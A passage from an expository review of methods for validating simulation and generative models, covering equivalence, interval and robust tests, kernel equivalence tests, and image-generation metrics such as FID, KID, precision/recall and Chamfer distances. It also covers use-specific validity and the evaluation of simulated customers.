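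Hofmann and colleagues also describe a barber who takes on a second barber for a trial day, builds a queueing model from that day's data and runs it 1,000 times. The barber gets a p-value of 0.001 in favour of expanding the shop, but every run depends on one day that may have been unusual. They point out that an effect size or a confidence interval computed from the same runs would be just as misleading.

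They also defend significance tests with a counterexample, programs that generate random numbers for simulations. These programs follow a fixed rule, so the hypothesis that their output is truly random is false. Researchers still test them with samples of up to 100 million numbers, because only samples that large can reveal the tiny biases that matter. They treat p-values down to 10⁻⁴ as inconclusive and reject a generator only when the p-value is around 10⁻⁸. A test of a false null hypothesis can therefore still be useful when even very small deviations matter to the user.

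Law prefers confidence intervals to tests. Hofmann and colleagues object that the intervals also become "ridiculously tiny" with huge samples. This is a problem if the analyst only checks whether the interval contains zero, since eventually it won't, but an advantage if the analyst checks whether the whole interval lies within a tolerable range.

### Equivalence tests

An equivalence test makes that second check. The model passes only if the data show that the difference is smaller than a chosen margin. Pharmacologists developed such tests to decide whether a cheaper drug works like an existing one. Robinson and Froese applied them to a model of forest growth in *Model validation using equivalence tests* (2004). They objected to using "the model is acceptable" as the null hypothesis, because a test with low power is then more likely to validate the model. In an equivalence test, the null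 hypothesis is that the model is unacceptable.

The simplest procedure is called two one-sided tests. Suppose that the analyst of the waiting times can tolerate a difference of up to 0.1 standard deviations in either direction. One test has the null hypothesis that the simulated mean is too high by 0.1 or more, and the other that it is too low by 0.1 or more. For an observed difference d, their z-values are

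(0.1 − d) / √(2/n) and (0.1 + d) / √(2/n)

The model passes at the 5% level if both one-sided test statistics exceed 1.645. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie entirely between −0.1 and 0.1.

With 100 cases per sample and an observed difference of 0.02, the smaller z is 0.57, so the model does not pass. The ordinary test finds no significant difference either (z = 0.14), so the analyst can conclude nothing. No model could pass with so few cases, because the interval extends 0.23 on each side of the estimate. With 1,000 cases, the smaller z is 1.79 and the model passes. With a million, the smaller z is 57 and the ordinary z is 14, so the difference is both highly significant and well within the margin.

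These figures assume that the observed difference is exactly 0.02. If the true difference is 0.02, the observed difference varies from sample to sample, and the model would pass only about 41% of the time with 1,000 cases per sample and about 80% with 2,000. Generating more cases narrows the interval, but with 100 real cases it always extends at least 0.16 on each side, so a margin of 0.1 requires more real data.

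Two one-sided tests on a mean can miss errors in individual predictions. A model that predicts too much growth for half the trees in a forest and too little for the other half could still get the average right. *A regression-based equivalence test for model validation* therefore tests both the means and the agreement between each prediction and its observation.

### A significant but small difference

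Human judges can also replace the classifier in a two-sample test. In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) used language models to write 570 hours of synthetic meetings for evaluating note-taking software. To check the meetings' realism, they showed pairs of excerpts, one real and one synthetic, to 24 people who work in meeting transcription. Each excerpt was 150 to 300 words long. The raters correctly identified the synthetic excerpt in 213 of 378 trials, or 56.3%. A test against guessing gives a p-value of 0.016, and Porada and colleagues accept that their meetings can be distinguished from real ones.

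The difference is small, however. If the raters recognised some synthetic excerpts with certainty and guessed at the rest, 56.3% would mean they recognised about one in eight. Accuracy was 79.6% (43 of 54) on a control set that a language model wrote without the revisions that made the other meetings more realistic. The p-value also depends heavily on the number of trials. With 56 correct answers out of 100, it would have been about 0.27.

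Porada and colleagues compare the result with chance and with the control set, but not with a margin. A 90% confidence interval for the raters' accuracy runs from about 52% to 61%, so the meetings would pass if the largest acceptable accuracy were 65% and narrowly fail if it were 60%. (This treats all the answers as independent, although each rater gave many of them.)

Synthetic data may differ from real data in ways that matter even when raters have low accuracy at telling them apart. Raters who correctly identified synthetic excerpts mentioned overly explicit agendas, very clean changes of topic and a near-absence of overlapping speech. Overlapping speech is hard to transcribe, so synthetic meetings with so little of it could make transcription software look better than it is, even if few raters noticed.

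### Sargent's interval test

Robert Sargent's interval test also uses a range of acceptable differences, but its null hypothesis is that the model is valid. In *Use of the Interval Statistical Procedure for Simulation Model Validation*, Sargent, Goldsman and Yaacoub (2015) write this hypothesis as L ≤ D ≤ U, where D is the model's mean minus the system's mean, and L and U are the limits of acceptable accuracy.

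The analyst plots the probability of accepting the model against D. The model builder's risk is the chance of rejecting a valid model, which is one minus this probability when D is inside the range. When D is outside the range, the plotted probability is the model user's risk, the chance of accepting an invalid model. The two risks add to 1 at each limit, because no test can distinguish a model on the limit from one just beyond it. The analyst therefore chooses how to divide the risk between builder and user at the limit, then collects enough data for each risk to fall quickly as D moves away from it.

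Sargent and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a single-server queue. On average, a customer arrives every ten minutes and takes five minutes to serve. The model has the correct averages but assumes a different distribution of service times, with less variation than the real one. They count the model as close enough if its mean time in the system, including waiting and service, is within one minute of the real mean. They choose a user's risk of 0.40 at each limit, which makes the builder's risk 0.60.

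The data are averages over batches of 750 customers, 15 batches from the system and 40 from the model. The means are 11.73 minutes for the system and 9.96 for the model, a difference of −1.78. At the chosen risks, the model passes only if the difference is between −0.907 and 0.907, so it fails. This is correct, since queueing theory gives a true difference of −1.8 minutes. Sargent and colleagues then change the lower limit to −2 minutes, and the same model passes on the same data.

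In another example, the system's service times vary less and the true difference is 0.61 minutes. With a user's risk of 0.30 at the limits, the acceptance region is ±0.837, so the model passes with an observed difference of 0.51. A risk of 0.30 is high for a procedure meant to protect the user. A risk of 0.05 would have shrunk the region to about ±0.49, and this valid model would have narrowly failed.

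At a user's risk of 0.05, the interval test leads to practically the same decisions as two one-sided tests, even though their null hypotheses are opposite. The choice of null hypothesis therefore matters less than the choice of which risk to limit.

### Robust tests

Robust tests also take closeness as the null hypothesis, but they limit the builder's risk. Lindsay and Liu trace the idea to Hodges and Lehmann, who in 1954 proposed a tolerance zone around the point null so that a test would reject only differences of practical importance. *On approximate validation of models* (2019) defines such a zone by how much of the data may be contaminated. At 5% contamination, for example, the null hypothesis includes any distribution in which about 95% of the data come from the model and the rest from elsewhere.

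The table compares a robust test with the ordinary test and the equivalence test, using the same margin of 0.1 and a 5% level. It shows the largest observed difference in means, measured in standard deviations, at which a model would still pass each test.

| Cases per sample | Ordinary test | Robust test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.33 | none |
| 1,000 | 0.088 | 0.17 | 0.026 |
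| 20,000 | 0.020 | 0.12 | 0.084 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.102 | 0.098 |

With a large enough sample, a model passes the ordinary test only if it matches the real data almost perfectly, whereas it passes the robust and equivalence tests if its error is within the margin. With a small sample, the robust test accepts models well outside the margin, and the equivalence test accepts none. A robust test is useful for avoiding needless repairs to a model that may be good enough, but passing it does not show that the model is close, because a poor model can also pass when the sample is small.

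### Kernel equivalence tests

Comparing means leaves out most of what a generative model can get wrong. In March 2026, Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, presented equivalence tests for whole distributions. For two samples, their measure of difference is the MMD, and the hypotheses are

H₀: MMD ≥ θ against H₁: MMD < θ

where θ is the margin. They also give versions based on a related measure, the kernel Stein discrepancy. It needs no generated sample, but the analyst must be able to compute the slope of the model's log-density, which is impossible for many simulators.

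The version of the test that uses a normal approximation subtracts θ² from the estimated MMD² and divides by the standard error. If the result is below −1.645, the distributions are declared equivalent at the 5% level. The approximation is good in large samples when the distributions are clearly different. When they are nearly the same, the estimate no longer follows a normal distribution, and the standard error can be too small. The approximation is therefore worst when the margin is small, and too many models are then declared equivalent.

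The bootstrap version avoids the normal curve. The MMD is a distance, so the true distance between the two distributions cannot exceed the observed distance between the samples plus the distance of each sample from its own distribution. Nobody can observe those last two distances, but randomly reweighting the data many times shows how large their sum is likely to be. Let η be the value that the sum exceeds only 5% of the time. The model passes if

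observed MMD + η < θ

This keeps the rate of false conclusions at or below 5% in large samples. The test is conservative because the true distance is usually well below the sum of the three parts.

Liu and Gandy tried the tests on artificial problems, repeating each experiment 100 times. With normal distributions that differed only in their means, the bootstrap test based on the Stein discrepancy controlled its error rate when the true difference was exactly at the margin. The normal version had more power but did not control its error rate. They also compared images of the handwritten digit 1 with a mixture of 1s and 3s, using the MMD on all 784 pixels. The normal version again accepted too many mixtures beyond the margin, while the bootstrap version avoided this problem and recognised identical distributions almost every time. The bootstrap version is therefore the safer choice when an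 analyst cannot check the normal approximation, though it may need more data.

### Who sets the margin

All these methods require someone to choose the margin. Hodges and Lehmann gave no detailed advice on how to do so in 1954, and in 2015 Sargent and colleagues still found little research on the question, although they said the choice should follow from the model's use. Their 2016 tutorial adds that the margin should usually be fixed before development begins or very soon after. Otherwise, an analyst who has seen the results can always find a margin that the model passes.

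It also matters who decides how close is close enough. Sargent and colleagues describe three arrangements, in which the model's developers, its users or, usually for large projects, an independent team decides whether it is valid. Developers benefit from a wide margin, but one that is too wide harms users. In medicine, regulators sometimes set the margin in advance.

In one of Law's cases, the US Air Force simulated a wing of bombers that had been available to fly 90% of the time. The model gave 87.3%, and the Air Force accepted the difference because that would still have provided enough bombers for its missions. It judged the error by the model's use, though Law does not mention a limit on the error set beforehand.

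A user can judge a margin stated in minutes or bombers. In Sargent's queue, the mean time in the system is 7.5 minutes plus 0.1 times the variance of the service times. The model assumes a variance of 25, so an error of up to one minute in the mean corresponds to a true variance between 15 and 35. Anyone who has timed the server can say whether that range is reasonable.

A margin in units of MMD is much harder to interpret. If the data and the model are both normal with a standard deviation of 1 and means that differ by 0.1, the MMD between them is 0.044 with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 and 0.019 with a bandwidth of 5. A margin of 0.03 would therefore exclude the model at the first bandwidth but not at the second. Liu and Gandy set the bandwidth from the distances between the data points, so the same margin θ can allow different amounts of error for different data sets. The MMD also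 combines different kinds of error. At a bandwidth of 1, a standard deviation that is 10% too large gives an MMD of 0.042, almost the same as the shift in the mean, although a user may care about only one of these errors.

One remedy is to alter real data by the largest acceptable amount, for example by shifting a mean, and use the MMD between the original and altered data as the margin. Other errors with the same MMD may still be more or less serious.

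### Choosing the margin from attainable power

Liu and Gandy propose a different solution, which is to calculate the margin from the data. They choose the smallest θ at which the bootstrap test is guaranteed a certain power, such as 80%, when the model is perfect. This gives

θ = η₉₅ + η₈₀

where η₉₅ and η₈₀ are the values below which the sampling noise falls 95% and 80% of the time. (η₉₅ is the η of the bootstrap test.)

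Substituting this θ into the rule for passing, observed MMD + η₉₅ < θ, leaves

observed MMD < η₈₀

The pass condition no longer depends on the 5% level. The model passes if the observed distance is no larger than noise alone might produce, which is what an ordinary significance test checks. As the samples grow, the noise shrinks, and so does the margin. Liu and Gandy prove that with this choice of margin, the probability of passing falls to zero for any imperfect model.

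Applied to the waiting times with 100 cases per sample, the same recipe gives a margin of 0.41 standard deviations for two one-sided tests, and the observed difference of 0.02 passes. With a million cases per sample, the margin is 0.004, and the same difference fails. The rule is identical to an ordinary two-sided test at the 20% level, with a non-significant result counted as a pass.

A margin chosen this way therefore defeats the purpose of an equivalence test, which is to keep the sample size from determining whether a model is good enough. Liu and Gandy's formula allows for a tolerated distance, θ′, which is added to the margin and does not shrink as the sample grows. But someone still has to choose θ′ based on the model's intended use, and the rule then becomes observed MMD < θ′ + η₈₀, which is a robust test.

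The conclusion that the distance is below θ is still statistically sound if the analyst reports θ and does not describe it as the largest acceptable error. Liu and Gandy say that margins chosen this way need a more intuitive interpretation. The calculation is more useful for planning. If 500 real cases could only establish that a mean is within 0.19 standard deviations, and the decision requires 0.1, the analyst knows before starting that 500 are too few.

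## The view that a distance should replace the verdict

If a test rejects all five of a developer's image generators, it doesn't show which is best. A verdict also can't show whether this week's version of a model improves on last week's if a large enough sample would reject both. A distance gives each model a number, so developers can rank models and follow one model through training. In *Demystifying MMD GANs*, Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018) used a distance to adjust the learning rate automatically during training.

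Classifier accuracy is also a number, but it cannot rank models once the classifier is always right. Bischoff and colleagues fitted two simple models to images of handwritten 1s: a single normal distribution and a mixture of 20 normal distributions. The mixture's digits look better, but a neural network distinguished both models' images from real ones with 100% accuracy.

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) reasoned in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* that any distance between the real and generated distributions can measure performance. But different distances often rank the same models differently.

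### The Fréchet distance and FID

Heusel and colleagues introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which became the standard score for image generators. It compares features of the images, because pixels are a poor guide to content. A white dog and a black dog, for example, differ in almost every pixel. Computing FID takes four steps:

1. Pass each image through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and record the 2,048 numbers that come out of its last pooling layer.
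2. Compute the mean vector μ_r and covariance matrix Σ_r of the real images' features. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, researchers normally use the whole training set.
3. Generate a large number of images, usually 50,000, and compute μ_g and Σ_g in the same way.
4. Calculate the Fréchet distance between the two sets of features:

FD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

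Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)². The samples 4, 5, 6 and 0, 5, 10 both have a mean of 5, but their standard deviations are 0.82 and 4.08, so the Fréchet distance between them is 10.7. The formula gives the squared Wasserstein distance between two normal distributions with these means and covariances, so doubling a shift in the mean quadruples its contribution to the score.

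To check that FID tracks image quality, Heusel and colleagues damaged real images in six ways, including blurring them, swirling them and covering parts with black rectangles. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage for all six. An earlier measure, the Inception Score, does not use real images. It is high when the network assigns each generated image confidently to one class and the images as a whole cover many classes.

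### KID

The Kernel Inception Distance (KID), from Bińkowski and colleagues, uses the same Inception features but replaces the Fréchet distance with the squared MMD. Its kernel is

k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³

where x·y is the dot product of two feature vectors and d is the number of features. The cubic power means that KID compares moments up to the third, so it can detect skewness, which FID ignores. KID also has an unbiased estimator, meaning that its average over many repeated samples equals the true value at any sample size. FID has none.

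*M3-Score* (2026), a set of measures for generated radiology images, uses Gaussian kernels, which are not limited to the first three moments. It averages over several bandwidths to detect differences at several scales.

### How the choice of distance decides what counts as a difference

Suppose a real variable is +1 or −1 with equal chance and a model generates values from a standard normal distribution. Both distributions have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The table shows five distances between them.

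| Distance | Value |
|---|---|
| Fréchet | 0 |
| MMD with KID's cubic kernel | 0 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.34 |
| Wasserstein-1 | 0.54 |
| Total variation | 1 |

The Fréchet distance is zero because the means and variances agree. Beyond these, the cubic kernel compares only the third moment, which is also 0 for both. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the gap between the cumulative curves at −1, where the real curve jumps to 0.5 while the normal curve has reached only 0.16. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average distance that normal values must move to reach the nearer of +1 and −1. The total variation distance is 1, its maximum, because a normal variable practically never equals +1 or −1, so a classifier that checked for those two values would always be right.

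None of these answers is wrong. The model is adequate for someone who needs only the variance, but not for someone who needs to know how often the variable falls outside the range from -2 to 2, because the model's values do so 4.6% of the time and the real ones never do.

Distances also differ in how the number of variables affects them. Bischoff and colleagues shifted one variable by one standard deviation and added up to 999 others that matched perfectly. The sliced Wasserstein distance had trouble detecting the shift, because most random directions are almost perpendicular to it. Only the classifier consistently detected it. A classifier's accuracy can also be high when the error in each variable is small. If every variable is independent and normal and the model shifts each by a quarter of a standard deviation, the best possible accuracy is 55% with one variable and 89% with 100.

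### Bias from sample size

FID is too high on average when the sample is finite, even for a perfect model. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) measured this indirectly by scoring random subsets of real ImageNet training images against the full training set. Subsets of 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 images had FIDs of 4.13, 1.37 and 0.85.

Vashist and colleagues conclude that a low FID is poor evidence that a model has learned the whole distribution, since under 1% of the training images is enough to get one. Multiplying each FID by its number of images gives about 41,300, 41,100 and 42,500, so the score is also almost exactly inversely proportional to the sample size. The same generator would therefore score much worse when evaluated on 10,000 images than on 50,000.

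Using the same number of images for every model removes most of this problem, but not all, because the size of the bias also depends on the model. A correction called FID∞ computes the score at several sample sizes and extrapolates to estimate what it would be with unlimited images. For the three subsets of real images, fitting a straight line to the scores against one over the sample size gives an estimate of about 0.03, close to the correct value of zero.

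### Generators that score better than real photographs

ImageNet has a separate validation set of 50,000 photographs. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that these photographs have an FID of 1.68 against the training images. Many recent generators score about 1.5 or lower, so by this measure their images are better than real photographs.

Yang and colleagues lowered the score further by training generators directly on the Fréchet distance. Every term in the formula has a gradient, but a reliable estimate takes about 50,000 images and a training step uses about 1,000. When they computed the distance from one batch at a time, a small generator's FID rose from 3.31 to 3.84. They instead kept running averages of the feature means and second moments over many batches, and computed gradients only through the newest batch. The small generator's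 FID then fell to 0.81. The FID of the largest generator, which produces an image in a single pass through the network, fell from 2.29 to 0.72.

A score of 0.72 is lower than the 0.85 that Vashist and colleagues got for 50,000 real training images. When they tested this generator with 100,000 images, its FID fell to 0.39, which is roughly the drop that sampling error alone would produce. If sampling error does explain the drop, hardly any of the remaining score reflects a real difference in means or covariances.

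Sampling error, however, probably accounts for only part of the validation images' score of 1.68. If the two groups' calculations are comparable, a random sample of training images would score about half that, and the rest comes from small differences between the training and validation sets. A generator fitted to the training set can avoid those differences without producing images that are more realistic than photographs.

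Yang and colleagues showed 17 participants pairs of grids, each with nine images of the same class, and asked which grid had the higher visual fidelity. In 2,929 votes, participants preferred images from the newly trained generators to those from the original versions, but they still preferred real validation images to those from even the best generator.

### A ratio averaged over six feature spaces

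Yang and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the features. Inception-v3 is an old network, and images that differ visibly may have similar Inception features. Bischoff and colleagues add that resizing or compressing the images can change their FID.

The proposed remedy is to use six networks, trained in different ways: Inception-v3, ConvNeXt-v2, DINOv2, MAE, SigLIP2 and CLIP. Their raw Fréchet distances are not comparable (the validation images score 0.04 with MAE and 57 with ConvNeXt-v2), so Yang and colleagues divide each by the distance for real validation images:

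ratio = FD(generated, training) / FD(validation, training)

The score is the average of the six ratios. Validation images score exactly 1, and the generator with an FID of 0.72 scores 4.86. That generator's ratio is 0.43 with Inception features but more than 10 with both SigLIP2 and CLIP, and those two ratios make up almost three quarters of the sum of all six.

The table shows results for copies of the same small generator trained on the Fréchet distance in different feature spaces. The CLIP ratio is an outside check, because none of the copies trained on CLIP features.

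| Features used in training | FID | CLIP ratio | Average of six ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 3.31 | 23.3 | 13.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.81 | 21.1 | 10.8 |
| ConvNeXt-v2 | 1.64 | 19.7 | 8.5 |
| DINOv2 | 4.89 | 15.8 | 8.5 |
| MAE | 6.42 | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| SigLIP2 | 7.71 | 10.8 | 5.9 |
| SigLIP2, Inception-v3 and MAE | 0.94 | 9.8 | 4.2 |

The CLIP ratio ranks the five copies that were each trained on a single feature space in the reverse order of FID. Yang and colleagues judge from samples that the copies trained on newer features draw better-formed objects, despite their worse FIDs. The human study included only generators trained on the combination of three feature spaces, so it did not test whether people prefer the SigLIP2 copy to the Inception copy.

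An attempt to exploit the Inception-based scores gave clearer evidence against FID. At 100 times the usual learning rate, the small generator reached an Inception Score of 660, against 232 for real validation images, and its FID improved from 3.31 to 2.09. But its images had obvious artifacts and unnatural colours, and the average ratio rose to 50.7.

Yang and colleagues do not consider the average ratio a replacement for human judgement. The ratio depends on which six networks they chose, and they believe that generated images have flaws that none of the six captures. It still compares only means and covariances, so it would miss an error like the ±1 example whatever the feature space. Developers could also train their models against the six networks, which would make the ratio a less reliable measure.

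The ratio partly addresses another weakness of FID, its lack of a scale for "good". An FID of 4 could come from a flawed generator or from 10,000 real photographs. Bischoff and colleagues recommend comparing any distance with the distance between two sets of real data, and the ratio includes this comparison. But it doesn't show how far above 1 is acceptable. Yang and colleagues interpret a ratio of 2 as meaning that generated images are "perceptually twice as far" from the training set as validation images are. But the Fréchet distance is a squared distance, so a ratio of 2 means about 1.4 times as far in feature space. No experiment links either number to what people perceive.

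### Fidelity and diversity

A single distance cannot show whether a model's images are unrealistic or too similar to one another. Paired metrics separately measure fidelity (how realistic the generated data are) and diversity (how much of the real distribution they cover).

The best-known pair is precision and recall. The analyst draws a ball around each real point in feature space, with a radius equal to that point's distance to its kth nearest real neighbour. Precision is the share of generated points that fall inside at least one ball. For recall, the analyst draws the balls around the generated points instead and measures the share of real points inside them.

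With k = 2 and the same real values (4, 5, 6) and generated values (0, 5, 10) as before, the balls around the real values cover the range from 2 to 8. Only one generated value is in that range, so precision is 1/3. The generated values are far apart, so their balls have radii of 5 and 10 and contain every real value, which makes recall 1. The model has low fidelity and apparently perfect diversity, although only one of its values is near the real ones.

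As this example suggests, isolated points have very large balls, so a single real outlier can raise precision by making distant generated points count as realistic. Density and coverage reduce this problem by using only the balls around real points and changing what is counted. Density is the average number of these balls that a generated point falls in, divided by k. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one generated point. In the example, density is 0.5 and coverage is 1.

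### Sanity checks on the metrics

In *Position*, Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) tested these metrics and four other pairs on artificial data, where the right answer is known. They wanted a metric to serve a clear purpose, have few settings, work with at most 1,000 real data points, have clear upper and lower bounds, give the same result after irrelevant changes such as a change of units, and run quickly.

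They turned these requirements into 15 checks with 30 pass criteria, and a program applied the criteria to results averaged over ten repetitions. In the simplest check, the real data come from a standard normal distribution in 1, 8 or 64 dimensions. The generated data come from a copy of that distribution whose mean moves from far on one side of the real mean to far on the other. To serve its purpose, a metric must peak when the two distributions coincide, at least 0.2 above its value at either end. To meet the bounds criterion, it must be within 0.05 of 1 at the centre and within 0.05 of 0 at both ends. It must pass in 1, 8 and 64 dimensions.

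All 12 metrics had the right general shape in this check, but only four, including density and coverage, met the bounds criterion. The table lists the number of passes across all the checks for the two main pairs.

| Metric | Purpose criteria passed (of 14) | Bounds criteria passed (of 13) | All criteria passed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 8 | 2 | 11 |
| Density | 8 | 8 | 18 |
| Recall | 5 | 4 | 9 |
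| Coverage | 5 | 7 | 13 |

No fidelity metric did better overall than density, and no diversity metric did better than coverage. Even density, which is about 1 for a perfect model, sometimes rose to around 200 for poor data in high dimensions.

Every metric failed the purpose criterion in a check that shifted one variable by six standard deviations and left up to 1,000 others matching. All the metrics rely on straight-line distance, and with 1,000 matching variables the shift lengthens a typical distance between two points by only about 1%. The metrics therefore miss an error that would be obvious in a histogram of the affected variable.

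Another check uses two cubes that share 20% of their volume, so Räisä and colleagues expect both fidelity and diversity to be 0.2. No metric came close to this value in every dimension tested, and none had stabilised by the time the samples, growing together, reached 1,000 points. Räisä and colleagues suggest the geometry is responsible. In 64 dimensions, cubes that share 20% of their volume overlap along 97.5% of each side, so almost every point has close neighbours in the other cube. Whether 0.2 is right therefore depends on whether the user cares about shared volume or closeness.

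Räisä and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that artificial data are unrealistic. They reply that simple data isolate one problem at a time, and that a metric that fails on simple data is unlikely to work on harder data. The second is that some checks may be flawed or irrelevant to a particular use. They think it very unlikely that removing those checks would leave any metric with a nearly perfect record. The third is that an imperfect metric can still be useful. They agree, provided its users know which failures could affect their data.

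The third objection has some merit for people who only want to rank models, because a ranking does not require values near 0 or 1. Räisä and colleagues draw this distinction, and conclude that no current metric can show whether a model is good in absolute terms. But even without the bounds criteria, the most successful metric, a probabilistic version of precision, passed only 9 of the 14 purpose criteria. For rankings, they recommend choosing metrics by the kind of error that matters. For example, ordinary precision is a reasonable choice for finding invented clusters, but a poor one if the data contain outliers.

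### The Chamfer distance

In November 2026, Vashist and colleagues proposed two metrics that don't use the balls. Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from each generated image to the nearest real one, and Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from each real image to the nearest generated one. Lower is better for both. If the real values are 4, 5 and 6 and the generated values are 0, 5 and 10, Chamfer-Fidelity is 2.67 and Chamfer-Coverage is 0.67.

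Vashist and colleagues motivate the change with an example in two dimensions. The real points are the corners of a regular pentagon. The generated points are its centre and the corners of another pentagon, 12% larger and rotated so that its corners point between those of the first. The two sets have no point in common, but their means and covariances match, so the Fréchet distance is 0. Precision, recall and coverage with k = 1 are all 1, but the Chamfer distances are about 0.72 and 0.66.

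They also added increasing amounts of noise to 5,000 real images and compared the results with the originals. Precision and recall stayed at 1.00 while Chamfer-Fidelity rose from 31.4 to 35.0. This experiment puts the older metrics at a disadvantage because each noisy image stays close to its own original, and so inside that image's ball. A generator's mistakes may not resemble noisy copies of the reference images.

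The new metrics often ranked trained generators differently from FID. The diffusion model DiT-XL/2, which takes 250 steps to make an image, has a worse FID than the one-step generator iMF-XL/2 (1.92 against 1.48) but better Chamfer-Fidelity (58.0 against 61.7) and slightly better Chamfer-Coverage. For one of the generators that Yang and colleagues trained on Inception features, FID improved from 1.65 to 0.39 while both Chamfer distances got worse.

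These comparisons change both the distance and the features, since FID uses Inception features and the Chamfer scores use DINOv2 features. The features cannot be the whole explanation, because the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features also disagrees with the Chamfer distances about some pairs of models. But the disagreement does not show which metric is right. The main evidence that Chamfer-Fidelity tracks realism is a series of example images that look worse as the distance grows.

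The Chamfer distances also depend on sample size. When real images were used in place of generated ones, Chamfer-Coverage fell from 10.57 with 10,000 images to 9.56 with 50,000. Vashist and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a denser sample covers the real images better, and they criticise recall for staying at about 0.5. Räisä and colleagues would count it as a defect, since they want a metric to settle at a stable value. A stable value is more useful for comparing models, because the number of generated images depends on the analyst rather than the model.

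Copying also scores well on the Chamfer distances, since a model that output stored reference images would get a perfect Chamfer-Fidelity of zero. *M3-Score* has an advantage here because it measures memorization separately from fidelity and coverage.

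## The view that a model is valid only for a stated use

A manager deciding whether to hire another cashier needs to know whether a queueing model would lead to the right decision, not how far the model is from the real queue. Law considers a model valid if people who use it make decisions similar to those they would make if they could experiment on the real system. Law therefore wants the analyst and the decision-maker to agree on specific questions and performance measures at the start. These determine how detailed the model must be and which of its outputs to compare with real data.

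In one of Law's cases, a paper-pulp plant had two machines and its managers wanted a third. Analysts first modelled the existing plant, and the model's throughputs for the two machines were within 0.4% and 1.1% of the real ones. Utilization, the share of time a machine is busy, was off by 2% and 11%, because the operator of the second machine was not following company policy. They then added a third machine to the model and found that the plant could meet its requirements without it. With enough data, a test on utilization would have rejected this model. But if the requirements concerned how much pulp the plant produced, the utilization error did not affect the decision. It would matter more to someone who wanted to schedule maintenance by hours of use.

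The use also determines how accurate the inputs need to be. If experts estimate a probability in the model at 0.75, Law advises also running the model with 0.70 and 0.80. If the results barely change, nobody needs a better estimate. Extra accuracy costs money, and past some point it no longer improves the decision.

The US Department of Defense requires accreditation, in which a project's sponsor officially certifies that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose. The main reason, Law writes, is that someone must take responsibility for relying on the model when lives and large sums of money may be at stake.

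### Checks on chosen quantities in physics

Particle physicists also check the quantities that matter to their work. Diefenbacher and colleagues list histograms of single variables, plots of pairs of variables, the relative rates of different processes, averages that theory predicts, and conservation laws. They consider these checks the easiest to interpret and note that a model can match the data on average while violating a physical law.

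For example, a particle at rest that decays into two others must give them equal and opposite momenta. Suppose that a generative model gets the first momentum right but adds a random error to the second, with a standard deviation 1% as large as that of the momentum. This widens the histogram of the second momentum by only 0.005%. If the momenta have a standard deviation of 1, the Fréchet distance is 0.00005, the same as for a shift of 0.007 in one mean. But in practically every generated event, the two momenta no longer add up to zero. Physicists infer that a particle has escaped the detector when momentum seems to be missing, so this error could spoil a search for such particles, though it would hardly affect a measurement of one particle's momentum.

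Checking each variable separately can miss errors, as with the heights and weights paired at random, and so can checking every pair of variables. Suppose that each event has three properties, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and that in real events their product is always +1. A model that generates the three properties independently matches every histogram of one property and every plot of two, but half of its events are impossible. A classifier that used all three could distinguish real events from generated ones with 75% accuracy. Diefenbacher and colleagues therefore recommend combining checks on physical quantities with tests on all the variables together.

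### A simulator of customers

Companies that build automated support systems want to test them on simulated customers before real customers use them. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) compared several measures of how realistic simulated customers are, and the measures gave conflicting results.

Veyret and colleagues used 97,419 text chats between customers and human support agents at a telecommunications company, with an average of 20 turns each. For each chat, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote a description of the customer's role (a television decoder that won't turn on, for example) and one of the agent's role. The researchers trained six small language models, with between 135 million and about one billion parameters, to play both roles. They used 87,677 of the chats for training and held out 4,871 for testing. They also used GPT-4o mini as a seventh simulator,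 giving it the role descriptions but no training on the chats.

Veyret and colleagues evaluated the simulators in two settings. In the first, a simulator read a real chat up to some point and wrote the customer's next message. In the second, it wrote a whole conversation by playing both roles in turn.

They ran a C2ST on each simulator's output with three classifiers. The first was mmBERT, a small language model that reads messages in context. The second counted words and short phrases, and the third did the same after a language model had translated everything into polite English. Translation lowered accuracy by only about 0.02 on average, so the accuracy of the word-count classifier did not depend mainly on spelling or tone.

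Sixteen volunteers from the company read pairs of whole conversations without knowing which were real, and chose the more realistic one or declared a draw. Veyret and colleagues converted the 333 votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Finally, they had GPT-4o mini grade the conversations from 0 to 5 on qualities such as coherence. The table shows the results for the simulators that the volunteers rated. The accuracies in it come from mmBERT.

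| Source of the customer | Classifier accuracy, single messages | Classifier accuracy, whole conversations | Human realism rating | GPT-4o mini's grade for customer coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | – | – | 1111 | 4.52 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.779 | 0.977 | 1103 | 4.82 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.800 | 0.998 | 992 | 4.77 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.636 | 0.986 | 947 | 4.43 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.929 | 1.000 | 845 | 4.98 |

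The classifier recognised Qwen's conversations almost every time, but the volunteers hardly distinguished them from real ones. An 8-point lead on the standard Elo scale means winning about 51% of comparisons. The evidence for a tie is weak, because if the votes were spread evenly over the ten possible pairings, only about 33 compared Qwen directly with real customers. That is too few to rule out that people would pick the real conversation 60% of the time.

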